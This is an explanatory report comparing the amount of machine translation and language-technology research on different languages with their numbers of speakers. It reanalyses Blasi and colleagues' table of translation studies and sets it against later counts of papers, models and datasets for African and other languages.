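# Which languages machine translation research studies, which need translation, and who goes without

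## What does it mean to compare translation research with the number of speakers?

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text or speech from one language into another. Researchers have studied some languages far more than others, and several of the languages they have neglected have very many speakers. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) counts 58 published studies of translation between English and German but only 2 between English and Bengali, although Bengali has far more speakers than German, about 233 million according to the paper's table.

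The 58 for German is the sum of 25 studies of translation from German into English and 33 of translation from English into German, so a paper that tested both may well be counted twice. The 2 for Bengali are both into English. To judge whether numbers like these are out of proportion, one has to know what counts as a study of a language, who counts as a speaker, and what a speaker gains from the research, each of which is less simple than it sounds.

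### Pairs and directions

A language pair is two languages between which a system translates, and each pair has two directions, which serve different people. A shopkeeper in Dhaka who wants to read an English web page needs English to Bengali, while a reader in London who wants to read a Bangladeshi newspaper needs Bengali to English. Both of the Bengali studies in the tally were on translation from Bengali to English.

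The number of translation directions grows much faster than the number of languages. Each of n languages can be translated into the n−1 others, which gives n(n−1) directions and half as many pairs. For 100 languages, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 directions, or 4,950 pairs, and English is the source or target in only 198 of those directions. For the world's 7,000 or so languages, there are about 49 million directions. Some sources call directions "pairs". Google wrote in April 2026 that its Translate service covers almost 250 languages and more than 60,000 potential language pairs, but these must be directions, since 250 × 249 = 62,250.

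Researchers won't study all 49 million directions one by one, and for most of them they don't need to, because a system can translate through a third language, usually English. In this method, called pivot translation, a system translates Bengali into Chinese by first translating the Bengali into English and then the English into Chinese. Errors accumulate across the two steps. Blasi and colleagues calculate that two steps that are each 80% accurate give 64% together. Translating through English also loses information. In *Omnilingual MT*, Meta's account of a system for 1,600 languages, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) point out that the English "you" marks neither gender nor number. A system that translates French into German through English may therefore translate the familiar "tu" as "ihr" or the formal "Sie" instead of "du".

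When Blasi and colleagues looked for the best way to translate between pairs of languages with no published results, English was the best pivot, or intermediate language, in almost every case, and often the only one. Counting English pairs is therefore less narrow than it looks, because the quality of translation between a language and English determines much of how well that language can be translated to and from all the others.

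### How a system learns

Translation systems learn mainly from parallel text, the same text in two languages. During training, the system receives a sentence in the source language and predicts its translation piece by piece. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make the human translation a little more probable. Repeating this over millions of sentences produces a usable translator.

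Parallel text exists only where somebody had a reason to translate, as parliaments, Indian government offices, Bible societies and software makers did. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Haddow, Bawden and colleagues, 2021) reports that Opus, the largest public collection of parallel text, had about 280 million sentences paired with English for French, 700,000 for Burmese and 35,000 for Fon, a West African language with some 2 million speakers. By the survey's figures, French has nine times as many speakers as Burmese but 400 times as much parallel text. All the Fon sentences came from a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, which the Witnesses have since had withdrawn over copyright.

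A low-resource language is one with little material of this kind, however many people speak it. Haddow and colleagues say any criterion for "little" must be arbitrary. Alastruey and colleagues based their limits on how translation quality changed with the number of parallel documents (mostly single sentences), which shifted at around 1 million documents and again at around 40,000, roughly a Bible plus one other source. They call a language low-resource if it has between 40,000 and 1 million documents, and extremely low-resource if it has between 1,000 and 40,000. If the Opus counts included all the available material, Burmese, with 30 million speakers, would be low-resource and Fon extremely low-resource.

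### How researchers score a translation

To test a system, researchers hold back some parallel text, have the system translate one side, and compare the output with the human version. For most of the period that the tally covers, they made the comparison with BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100. BLEU looks at sequences of one, two, three and four words in the machine's output and checks what share of each also occurs in the human translation. Writing those shares as p₁ to p₄,

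BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for output that is shorter than the human version.

Suppose the human translator wrote "the clinic opens at nine tomorrow morning" and the machine produced "the clinic opens at ten tomorrow morning". Six of the seven single words match, as do four of the six two-word sequences, two of the five three-word sequences and one of the four four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so there is no length penalty, and the BLEU score is about 49. That is a respectable score, but a patient who relied on the translation would arrive an hour late. A correct paraphrase in different words could score close to zero. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, where some of these scoring errors even out.

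BLEU scores are also hard to compare between languages, and averaging doesn't fix this. Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, give the example "I will have been programming", which is five words in English but could be a single word in a language that marks tense and person with endings. A system that gets one part wrong still gets credit for the other English words, but gets none for the single long word. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) reports that BLEU was misleading for languages of this kind, including Bantu and Native American ones. BLEU also relies on word boundaries, and *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) notes that Burmese and Khmer don't put spaces between words. Even within one language, the score depends on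 how a researcher splits up the text, as *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) showed by scoring the same system's output under several schemes.

How far this can mislead shows in a controlled experiment by Bugliarello and colleagues. They trained 40 systems on the same 190,733 sentences from the European Parliament, between English and 20 other languages. Finnish to English scored 38.2 BLEU and English to Finnish only 30.5, so Finnish looks like the harder target. They then measured how many bits of uncertainty about the translation disappear once the system has seen the source sentence:

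XMI(S → T) = H(T) − H(T | S)

Here H(T) is a language model's uncertainty about the target sentence on its own, and H(T | S) is the translation system's uncertainty given the source. On this measure the order reversed, with the system conveying 98.0 bits into Finnish and 92.1 into English. Translation into Finnish had ranked lower before because Finnish is harder to generate.

The 2021 study by Blasi and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, dividing each score by 70, the highest they had found (for Serbian and Croatian). Their comparisons of quality across languages therefore have the same problem, though their counts of studies don't. Newer work relies on language models as judges, and *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports results from a 2026 contest between scoring methods. The top-ranked entry, which used the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, agreed with human raters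 clearly better than a BLEU variant did, scoring 0.830 against 0.725 on a combined measure.

### Shared tasks, and translation at the end of 2026

Many translation studies come out of shared tasks, public contests in which teams build systems for the same languages and test data. The best known is run by the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers chose 23 translation directions for this year's general contest (WMT, 2026). English is the source in 19 of them and the target in none. The list includes translation into German from both English and Czech, but it leaves out Bengali. Every team has to submit a paper describing its system, so a single decision about which languages to include can lead to dozens of publications, and a count of studies partly reflects such decisions.

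In late 2026 people translate by machine mainly with dedicated systems, which do nothing else, or with general language models, which translate when a user asks. Among the dedicated systems, Tencent's Hy-MT3 handles 102 languages and Meta's Omnilingual MT more than 1,600. In Tencent's tests, the general models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 scored somewhat above the best dedicated system when given time to reason before answering. The two kinds overlap, since Meta built its system on the general model Llama 3 and Google Translate now uses Gemini. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, entered all 23 directions of this year's contest by having language models write a pool of candidate translations and then vote between them two at a time. With either kind, a single model serves many languages, and what it learns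 from one can carry over to a similar one. So a translation direction that nobody has worked on may now have a decent system, whereas a decade ago it generally had none of its own.

### Who counts as a speaker

Most native speakers of a very large language are easy to count in principle, but people who learned it later are harder to count. Alastruey and colleagues cite estimates from SIL International, which publishes the language catalogue Ethnologue. By these estimates, slightly less than half of humanity has one of the 20 most used languages as a first language, while 88% use one of the top 200 as a first or second language. Developers of a system that covers those 200 languages can therefore claim that it reaches 88% of the world, though it reaches many of those people in a language they learned at school or at work. Google probably also counts second-language speakers when it says that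 Translate supports 95% of the world's population.

Counting second-language speakers can greatly change the number of studies per speaker. Haddow and colleagues give French 267 million first-language speakers, but that figure is far too high and must include people who learned French as a second language. Blasi and colleagues, who also drew on Ethnologue, give French 47.1 million. The 29 French studies they counted come to about 0.6 per million speakers with the smaller figure and 0.1 with the larger.

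The figure may be so low because it leaves out people who also speak English, as the column heading, "pop" with a subscript "−eng", suggests. That would also explain the equally low 30.4 million for German. Leaving these people out makes sense for translation to and from English, since a Berliner who reads English comfortably has less use for an English–German system, but it means the column should not be read as a plain count of speakers.

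The comparison also depends on what counts as one language. Researchers mostly follow ISO 639-3, an international standard that gives each language a three-letter code but also has codes for groups of varieties, such as Arabic. A Moroccan and an Iraqi speaking as they do at home may struggle to understand each other, and both varieties differ from the Modern Standard Arabic used in newspapers. "Chinese" likewise includes Mandarin, Cantonese and others. Blasi and colleagues added up populations across such varieties and assumed that every speaker finds the standard version comprehensible and acceptable, which they concede is an oversimplification. This assumption makes the large groups look better served than they are, because a study of Modern Standard Arabic then counts for Moroccan speakers too. WMT now avoids some of this problem by specifying Egyptian Arabic as its target. It also lists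 Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately, though they differ partly in script.

### Attention, quality and access

Research attention is the amount of published work on a language or language pair. It doesn't directly measure quality, which is how well the best available system translates, or access, which is whether a given person can use that system. People often confuse the three, usually by inferring bad translation from few studies, and then no translation from bad translation.

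Research attention and translation quality are linked, but only loosely. Companies build widely used systems without publishing their methods, so a language can be translated better than the amount of published research on it would suggest. Data from related languages can also help. Alastruey and colleagues found that their system translated some languages well despite having fewer than 1,000 parallel documents for each. After inspecting these languages by hand, they suspected that the reason was close relatives with plenty of text. Quality can also differ between the two directions of a language pair. Their system does better than trivially when translating from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200, since a model can often interpret text in a language that it cannot write.

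Google Cloud's *Translate text*, a documentation page with details from early 2025, offered customers two specialised translation models. The one Google described as its highest in quality supported 19 languages, including German and Hindi but not Bengali. The other model, which was older and faster, supported 189. Bengali speakers therefore had machine translation, but not the higher-quality model that German speakers could choose. Alastruey and colleagues define "underserved" by this kind of access, that is, by whether a community can use the full range of language tools in its native language. They distinguish it from "low-resource", which describes the amount of data available.

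### The study behind the tally

Damián Blasi of Harvard, Antonios Anastasopoulos of George Mason University and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon released the study as a preprint in 2021. The final version appeared in May 2022 at the Dublin meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scientific society. They wanted to know how the benefits of language technology are distributed across the world's languages and their speakers, for which languages more work would be worthwhile, and whether wealth or population better predicts where researchers put their effort. They examined six technologies, including translation, speech synthesis and question answering.

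For translation, they collected more than 500 published results from the WMT contests and IWSLT, a similar series focused on spoken language, and more than 50 studies from three years of leading conferences. Together these covered 101 languages. They combined population figures from Ethnologue with trade figures from the World Trade Organisation to estimate demand, meaning how much translation each language or language pair needs.

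Blasi and colleagues made a separate and much larger count of papers on language processing in general, using the ACL Anthology, an open archive that then held over 60,000 papers. A program searched each paper for the names and codes of languages, and they filtered out false hits from languages whose names are also ordinary English words, such as She, Even and Male. They treated any remaining mention as a sign that the research involved the language. This method overstates research on languages that papers mention only in passing, and it misses work that researchers publish elsewhere or in languages other than English. The Japanese society for language processing alone published 396 papers at its 2020 conference.

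## How many translation studies does each language get for its number of speakers?

German gets about 1.9 translation studies per million speakers and Bengali about 0.009, a more than 200-fold difference. The counts come from an appendix table in the 2021 preprint by Blasi and colleagues, which lists the number of speakers of thirty languages and the number of studies of translation between each language and English. The rates in the last column below, and the shares and correlations that follow, were calculated for this report from those counts.

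| Language | Speakers (millions) | Studies into English | Studies out of English | Total | Studies per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 908.8 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.022 |
| Spanish | 358.8 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 0.031 |
| Hindi | 299.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.013 |
| Bengali | 232.8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Portuguese | 207.7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.029 |
| Arabic | 205.4 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 0.073 |
| Russian | 145.6 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 0.103 |
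| Japanese | 128.0 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 0.086 |
| Swahili | 89.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.022 |
| Malay | 80.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.025 |
| Korean | 77.3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.052 |
| Vietnamese | 76.0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0.132 |
| Marathi | 73.0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.027 |
| Tamil | 72.0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.028 |
| Turkish | 65.9 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.197 |
| Gujarati | 48.3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.041 |
| French | 47.1 | 12 | 17 | 29 | 0.616 |
| Indonesian | 43.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.046 |
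| Italian | 42.8 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.327 |
| Urdu | 35.0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.057 |
| Burmese | 31.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.064 |
| Malayalam | 30.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| German | 30.4 | 25 | 33 | 58 | 1.908 |
| Oromo | 28.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.036 |
| Uzbek | 27.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ukrainian | 27.3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.147 |
| Polish | 25.0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.080 |
| Azerbaijani | 19.5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.359 |
| Sinhala | 17.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.114 |
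| Romanian | 16.8 | 13 | 11 | 24 | 1.429 |

### What went into the counts

The entries in the table sum to 268, but Blasi and colleagues don't explain how they got that number of "studies" from their 500 or more contest results and 50-odd conference studies. Some contest results are missing because the table covers only pairs that include English, which excludes French and German or Hindi and Marathi, and because it leaves out smaller languages such as Czech. It is also unclear whether one study means a paper, a team's contest entry or a whole contest, so the numbers are best read as a rough index of activity.

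The conference part is also a small sample. Blasi and colleagues say it covers the last three years, although the proceedings they cite run from 2016 to 2020. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) searched the main conferences of the same scientific society for papers that compared at least two translation systems. They found 769 from 2010 to 2020, including 312 from the last three of those years. Their search included a few conferences that Blasi and colleagues did not cover, but 50-odd studies still can't be much more than a sixth of the relevant papers. Since contest results outnumber the conference studies by about ten to one, the table probably reflects the contest organisers' choice of languages more than anything else.

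### Shares and rates

German has 58 of the 268 entries, or 22%, but only 0.9% of the table's speakers. If a paper that tested both directions counts twice, there may be as few as 33 separate German studies, which would still be more than any other language's total. German, French and Romanian together have 41% of the entries and 2.7% of the speakers. Fourteen languages have two studies or fewer. Together they have 24% of the speakers and 9% of the entries, and all except Polish are Asian or African.

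A language with ten times the speakers doesn't obviously need ten times the studies, because a method that translates Mandarin well serves every Mandarin speaker. It therefore wouldn't be sensible to aim for studies in proportion to speakers, which would split the same 268 entries so that German had 2, Bengali 18, Hindi 23 and Mandarin 70. A low rate alone is also weak evidence of neglect. Mandarin and Swahili have the same rate, 0.022 studies per million speakers, even though Mandarin has 20 studies and Swahili has 2. The evidence is stronger for Bengali and Hindi than for Mandarin, because they also have very few studies in total.

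Comparing languages of about the same size avoids this problem. Romanian has 24 studies, while Sinhala, with slightly more speakers, has 2. French has 29 studies to Gujarati's 2, and Italian has 14 to Indonesian's 2. Malayalam has almost exactly as many speakers in the table as German, but no studies.

### Whether larger languages get more studies

A rank correlation can test whether larger languages tend to have more studies, without assuming that studies should be proportional to speakers. It ranks the thirty languages by speakers and again by studies, then compares each language's two ranks. Languages with equal counts share the average of the places they occupy, so the eleven languages with 2 studies each, which fill places 17 to 27, all rank 22nd. Mandarin ranks 1st for speakers and 4th for studies, Bengali 4th and 22nd, German 23rd and 1st, and Romanian 30th and 3rd.

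Squaring the thirty differences and adding them up gives D = 3,308.5. The correlation is then

ρ = (Sx + Sy − D) / (2 × √(Sx × Sy)) = 1,073 / 4,380 ≈ 0.245

where Sx (2,247.5) and Sy (2,134) measure how spread out the two sets of ranks are. Sy is a little smaller because of the ties. A value of 1 would mean that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

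The relation is weak and could easily be due to chance. If the numbers of speakers and studies were unrelated, about one in five sets of thirty languages would give a correlation at least this far from zero (t = 1.34, p ≈ 0.19). With thirty languages, ρ has to reach about 0.36 to pass the usual 5% test.

This doesn't prove that there is no relation. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.56, so the correlation could still be fairly strong. The table also contains only languages with at least 16.8 million speakers. Over all 7,000 or so languages the correlation would almost certainly be higher, because only 101 of them appear anywhere in the collected results and most of the rest are small. Large languages are more likely to be studied at all, but among large languages, the number of speakers does not predict well how much research each one gets.

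### Into English and out of it

Of the 268 entries, 155 are for translation into English and 113 for translation out of it. German and French narrow the gap because both have more studies out of English than into it. The other 28 languages together have 118 studies into English and 63 out of it, nearly two to one.

Ten languages have studies into English and none in the other direction: Bengali, Malay, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Indonesian, Urdu, Burmese, Oromo and Polish. Malayalam and Uzbek have none in either direction. By this tally, nobody had published on translating English into twelve of the thirty languages. Those twelve have 757 million speakers between them, 22% of the table's total. Korean's four studies, for example, all concern helping English readers with Korean text.

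The rank correlation between a language's number of speakers and its number of studies is also weaker for translation out of English (0.15) than into English (0.24).

### Faults in the table

Some of those zeros are wrong. In *Findings of the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT20)*, Barrault, Biesialska and colleagues (2020) list English to and from both Tamil and Polish among the new directions in that year's contest, which had 22 in all. They prepared 1,000-line test sets for English to Tamil and English to Polish. *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (Chen, Lee and colleagues) covers Tamil in both directions. Blasi and colleagues say they covered every WMT contest, and they cite the 2020 findings, so they should have counted at least one study of translation from English into each language.

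The table also seems to undercount studies of Polish-to-English translation. The Machine Translation Archive's *Index of Languages*, a bibliography arranged by translation direction, lists Polish-to-English systems from the IWSLT contests of 2012 and 2013. Those two would account for the table's count of 2 without including any work from 2020.

Adding one study each for translation from English into Tamil and Polish cuts the number of languages studied in only one direction from ten to eight and lowers the overall correlation slightly, to 0.22. The change doesn't affect Bengali, which wasn't in the 2020 contest. The contest did include Inuktitut, in both directions, though only some tens of thousands of people speak it.

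The table also leaves out Telugu and Punjabi, though it includes Romanian, which has far fewer speakers than either. Its rows are numbered from 1 to 30, as if these were the thirty largest languages. A lack of studies can't be the reason for the omission, because the table lists Malayalam and Uzbek with none. Telugu and Punjabi probably have few studies too, in which case adding them would weaken the correlation further. The rows for Malay and Indonesian may also overlap, because the table's code for Malay is a group code that includes Indonesian.

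A more serious problem is that the column of speakers seems to leave out people who also speak English, and so to undercount speakers of German and French. That would help to explain why Dutch is missing. But the appendix doesn't define the column's heading, and neither do the notes to *Measuring the Global Utility of Language Technologies*, the data and code that Neubig released, according to the notes, in "somewhat unpolished form".

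The correlation depends on this. If German and French had 80 million speakers each, close to the usual figures for native speakers, and nothing else changed, the correlation would rise from 0.245 to 0.37, which is just significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.04). A thorough correction would also change the figures for other languages, so 0.37 isn't the true value either. But since changing two rows is enough to make the correlation significant, this table is only weak evidence that research ignores population.

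The comparison between German and Bengali is much more reliable. If German were counted as having 80 million speakers, it would have about 0.7 studies per million speakers, still 84 times the rate for Bengali. The language closest to German in size would then be Malay, which has 2 studies to German's 58.

The tally also could not include companies' unpublished systems or papers from local conferences. For some languages, local papers make up most of the literature. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) found that Sinhala papers are published mostly at regional engineering conferences and Sindhi papers mostly in regional journals. Very few of either are in the ACL Anthology.

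Bengali would need 18 studies to match the average rate in the table, and it's quite plausible that the missing 16 were published in Indian and Bangladeshi venues. To match German's rate, it would need 444, or about 170 if German has 80 million speakers. It's much less plausible that so many studies are missing, particularly as German researchers have local venues too.

These faults therefore don't explain the large gaps. A few European languages get far more of this research than Asian and African languages with similar numbers of speakers, and for languages other than German and French, most of the work is on translation into English. But the exact rates and individual zeros are unreliable. A language with 2 studies in the table might actually have 5 or 10, so the order of the languages near the bottom means very little.

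### An earlier count, and the lack of a newer one

A count from 2013 helps to show how much the number of studies found for each language depends on where one looks. For *Beyond bitext*, a short opinion piece, Lopez and Post went through the papers at that year's ACL conference and found 51 with translation experiments. They recorded the language pair and kind of text each paper used for testing, and listed every combination that occurred more than once.

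| Direction | Papers testing on government or news text | Papers testing on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 25 | 3 |
| Spanish to English | 6 | – |
| Arabic to English | 5 | 3 |
| French to English | 5 | 2 |
| German to English | 5 | – |
| Japanese to English | – | 4 (patents) |
| Czech to English | 3 | – |
| English to German | 3 | – |
| Urdu to English | 2 | – |

Lopez and Post counted only conference papers, and about half of those covered Chinese to English, five times as many as German to English. Blasi and colleagues, who relied mainly on contest results, counted 25 studies from German into English and 16 from Mandarin. A likely reason for the difference is that the contests have long favoured European languages, but the counts also cover different periods, so it's impossible to be certain.

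In the 2013 count, the most-studied language was the one with the most speakers, so researchers don't neglect populous languages as a rule. But both counts show research heavily concentrated on a few languages, with almost none on some other very large ones. Lopez and Post name neither Hindi nor Bengali, although they mention languages that appeared only in individual papers, including Kirghiz and Uyghur. Three papers accounted for most of these less-studied languages.

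Research favoured English even more strongly in 2013. The numbers in the list add up to 66, because some papers tested several languages, and 63 of those 66 are for translation into English. Lopez and Post say that a few other papers studied translation out of English or between two other languages.

Their count also covers the kind of text researchers translated, which Blasi and colleagues' table leaves out. Government documents and news make up 54 of the 66. A language can therefore have plenty of studies but little research on translating a text message or a doctor's instructions. Lopez and Post complain of this, pointing out that people want to read blogs, forums and reviews in other languages for the same reasons they read them in their own.

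No newer count of translation studies by language pair seems to exist. The Machine Translation Archive is the closest in form, but its entries appear to stop in 2014, and it includes loosely related work. Both papers it lists under Marathi to English are about converting names from one script to another. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) counted Google Scholar results for the phrase "neural machine translation" together with each language's name. That count doesn't show which languages researchers paired or in which direction, and it includes passing mentions. The results were also so noisy that 240 languages had to be removed by hand, including Swati, which is also a common Indian name.

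The 2024 review *Current State-of-the-Art of Bias Detection and Mitigation in Machine Translation* counted papers by language, but only those on bias in translation. German and Spanish appeared in 14 papers each, French in 7 and Hindi in 2. Its searches named particular languages, which will have affected these counts. The evidence on language pairs therefore ends with conference papers from 2020, before general language models became a common way to translate.

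## Do newer and broader counts show the same pattern?

The newer counts include more languages and later years, but they cover all of language processing, including speech recognition and sentiment analysis, and translation is a modest part of that. In *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025) classed 276 of 1,902 papers on African languages, or about 15%, as dealing with translation. That share is probably shrinking. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, de Gibert and de Gibert (2026) say that translation research has declined as the field has turned towards language understanding. They give no figures for the field, only a chart for Esperanto, where the early papers were mostly about translation and later ones cover a wider range of topics.

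More papers on a language need not mean more papers on translating it. But the broader counts can show whether the weak link between number of speakers and number of studies in the 2021 translation table came only from looking at thirty languages and a few contests.

### African languages

Belay and colleagues searched two databases for papers from 2005 to 2025 whose title or abstract named an African country, an African research group or one of 517 African languages. Two language models sorted the 36,494 results, and people checked 2,281 candidates and kept 1,902. Seventeen languages had more than 20 papers each. The speaker figures include second-language speakers, and the last column divides papers by speakers.

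| Language | Speakers (millions) | Papers | Papers per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 57 | 204 | 3.6 |
| Swahili | 150 | 140 | 0.93 |
| Twi | 9 | 105 | 11.7 |
| Yoruba | 46 | 84 | 1.8 |
| Hausa | 77 | 73 | 0.95 |
| Afrikaans | 7 | 47 | 6.7 |
| Oromo | 37 | 42 | 1.1 |
| Zulu | 27 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Igbo | 31 | 39 | 1.3 |
| Wolof | 5 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 10 | 29 | 2.9 |
| Sesotho | 6 | 28 | 4.7 |
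| Xhosa | 19 | 28 | 1.5 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 121 | 25 | 0.21 |
| Sepedi | 6 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Tigrinya | 9 | 24 | 2.7 |
| Setswana | 14 | 24 | 1.7 |

Amharic has 17 times as many papers per speaker as Nigerian Pidgin. Belay and colleagues call the correlation between the numbers of speakers and papers weak, and once describe it as "little to no direct correlation", but they don't give a coefficient. The rank correlation for their table is 0.43, higher than the 0.245 for the translation table. With only 17 languages, the 0.43 could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

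The count of 105 papers for Twi looks too high. "Twi" is the first three letters of "Twitter", and sentiment analysis, which often uses tweets, is one of the most common topics in the collection. A search that matched parts of words would have counted papers on tweets in other languages as papers on Twi. Belay and colleagues don't say whether their search did this. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, matched only whole words in a similar search, so that the language name "Ewe" wouldn't be found inside "fewer".

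Leaving Twi out raises the correlation to 0.53. Leaving out Nigerian Pidgin as well would raise it to 0.72, but there is no comparable reason to distrust the Pidgin figure, and removing the languages that fit worst always improves a correlation. The table also omits every language with 20 papers or fewer, including some with many speakers, such as Lingala.

Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, avoided the problem with short names by reading 734 papers from 2019 to 2024 and recording the languages by hand. They found that 11 of the 20 most-studied African languages were also among the 20 most spoken, which they describe as a close match. The overlap is far larger than chance would produce, since 20 languages drawn at random from Africa's 2,000 or so would include, on average, 0.2 of the 20 most spoken. But some of the match may come from the search,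 which used the names of 53 languages that a Meta translation system already covered. The other nine most-studied languages were less widely spoken, including Tsonga, a South African language with 2.5 million speakers.

The two surveys therefore disagree more in wording than in substance. Both show that the 2021 translation table is badly out of date for Africa. Alabi and colleagues found about 47 papers from 2019 and more than 207 from 2023, and translation was the second most common task. Translation accounts for 15% of the papers in Belay and colleagues' collection. If the same share holds for Swahili, about 20 of the 140 Swahili papers deal with translation, compared with 2 in the 2021 table.

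### Models on Hugging Face

Papers are only one trace of research effort. Occhini and colleagues counted the models and datasets available for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They then fitted a line to the relation between speakers and models, with both on logarithmic scales:

log(models) = a + 0.312 × log(speakers)

If the number of models rose in proportion to the number of speakers, the slope would be 1. With a slope of 0.312, a language with ten times as many speakers as another has on average about twice as many models (10^0.312 ≈ 2.05), or about a fifth as many per speaker.

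Differences in the number of speakers account for about 30% of the variation in the number of models, measured on the logarithmic scale (R² = 0.304). The correlation is 0.55, and it doesn't depend on a few very large languages, since it falls only to 0.51 without the 20 most spoken. But the regression covers only the 1,732 languages that have at least one model. Many of the others have very few speakers, so including them would probably strengthen the correlation.

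Individual languages can fall far from the line. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin has few models as well as few papers, with 10 models for some 85 million speakers, so its low paper count is probably not just an accident of the search. Chittagonian, spoken by about 13 million people, mostly in Bangladesh, has one model.

To measure how concentrated the models and datasets are, Occhini and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language has the same number and close to 1 when a single language has them all. They got 0.910, about the same as if 9% of the languages shared everything equally and the rest had nothing. A model that covers a hundred languages counts once for each of them, which makes the distribution look more even than the work behind it. When they kept only models and datasets made for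 a single language, the coefficient rose to 0.966, as it would if 3.4% of the languages shared everything equally.

The number of models also roughly follows a power law, falling in proportion to a power of a language's rank. The power is 0.89 down to about rank 116, so the 100th language has about 54% as many models as the 50th. Beyond that it is 1.69, so the 400th language has only about 31% as many as the 200th. English has roughly ten times as many models as expected from its rank.

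Archived copies of the site from 2020 onward show that English has gained as many as 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola, have gained about four a year. Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divide is widening exponentially. The absolute gap has widened, but it would have done so even if every language had grown at the same rate. Their measure of how far the counts strayed from a power law with an exponent of 1 rose from 0.417 in 2020 to 1.130 in 2023, then fell to 0.668 in 2024, which isn't a steady exponential trend. There is good evidence that the poorly served languages haven't caught up, but weaker evidence that they are falling further behind in relative terms.

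These counts don't measure quality. Occhini and colleagues say that a model's presence shows only that somebody directed effort at a language, not that the model works. For many languages, nobody could easily check whether it does, because test sets are missing. They searched the ACL Anthology for published test sets and found that a language ranked below about 196th by number of models is more likely than not to have none.

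### Large and small languages

An older count found few small endangered languages mentioned in research papers. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) used Ethnologue's classes to group 6,420 languages by size and vitality, then searched the full text of ACL Anthology papers for their names. Of the 217 large languages with institutional backing, such as use in schools or government, 134 appeared in at least one paper (62%). Of the 2,162 small endangered languages, 188 did (9%).

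That comparison mixes size with status. Among languages with institutional backing in the same data, 62% of the large ones appeared, compared with 20% of the mid-sized ones and 18% of the small ones. Size therefore matters even when status is similar. Still, 83 of the large institutional languages didn't appear at all, even though one passing mention was enough to count.

*ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026), the newest and widest comparison, scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100. The score combines a language's presence in text collections, models and test sets with the amount of parallel text and the number of grammars and dictionaries. Nearly three-quarters of the languages score below 10, and only 2.4% score above 50. The score measures resources rather than research papers, but a language usually gets test sets and models because researchers have worked on it.

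### How the choice of source changes the answer

Researchers often judge how well supplied a language is by looking in a catalogue of datasets. *Beyond Catalogue Counts* (Tan and Duan, 2026) tested this practice for the 200 most widely spoken languages, using two well-known catalogues: the LRE Map, to which authors submit their own datasets, and the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes datasets under licence. Neither catalogue listed any datasets for 118 of the languages. Another 23 had fewer than 0.1 datasets per million speakers, averaged over the two catalogues.

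Tan and Duan then searched up to 400 papers for each of these 141 languages and followed the citations. A language model picked out 812 apparent dataset mentions, and people checked them all, leaving 609 distinct datasets in 53 languages. The count rose from 34 datasets in the catalogues to 196 in the literature for Indonesian, from 14 to 41 for Marathi, and from 1 to 31 for Assamese. Nepali, which neither catalogue listed, had 30.

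Anyone using only the catalogues would have concluded that almost nobody had built datasets for Nepali. The literature search also has gaps. It found only 2 datasets for Min Nan Chinese, although the Linguistic Data Consortium alone lists 7, and it mostly missed papers in languages other than English. It found no datasets for 88 of the 141 languages. It found only 4 for Akan, which includes Twi, compared with 10 for Yoruba, which is another reason to doubt that Twi has more papers than Yoruba.

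The larger counts are not evidence against a gap between languages, because a literature search also finds more mentions of well-catalogued languages. In a preliminary run over all 200 languages, Tan and Duan's program found 7,299 mentions, not yet checked by hand. If these include the 812 from the first search, the remaining 59 languages account for 89% of the total, or about 110 mentions each, compared with about 6 for each of the 141 languages in the first search. Changing the source greatly raised the counts for some languages, but most of the activity still involved the same languages as before.

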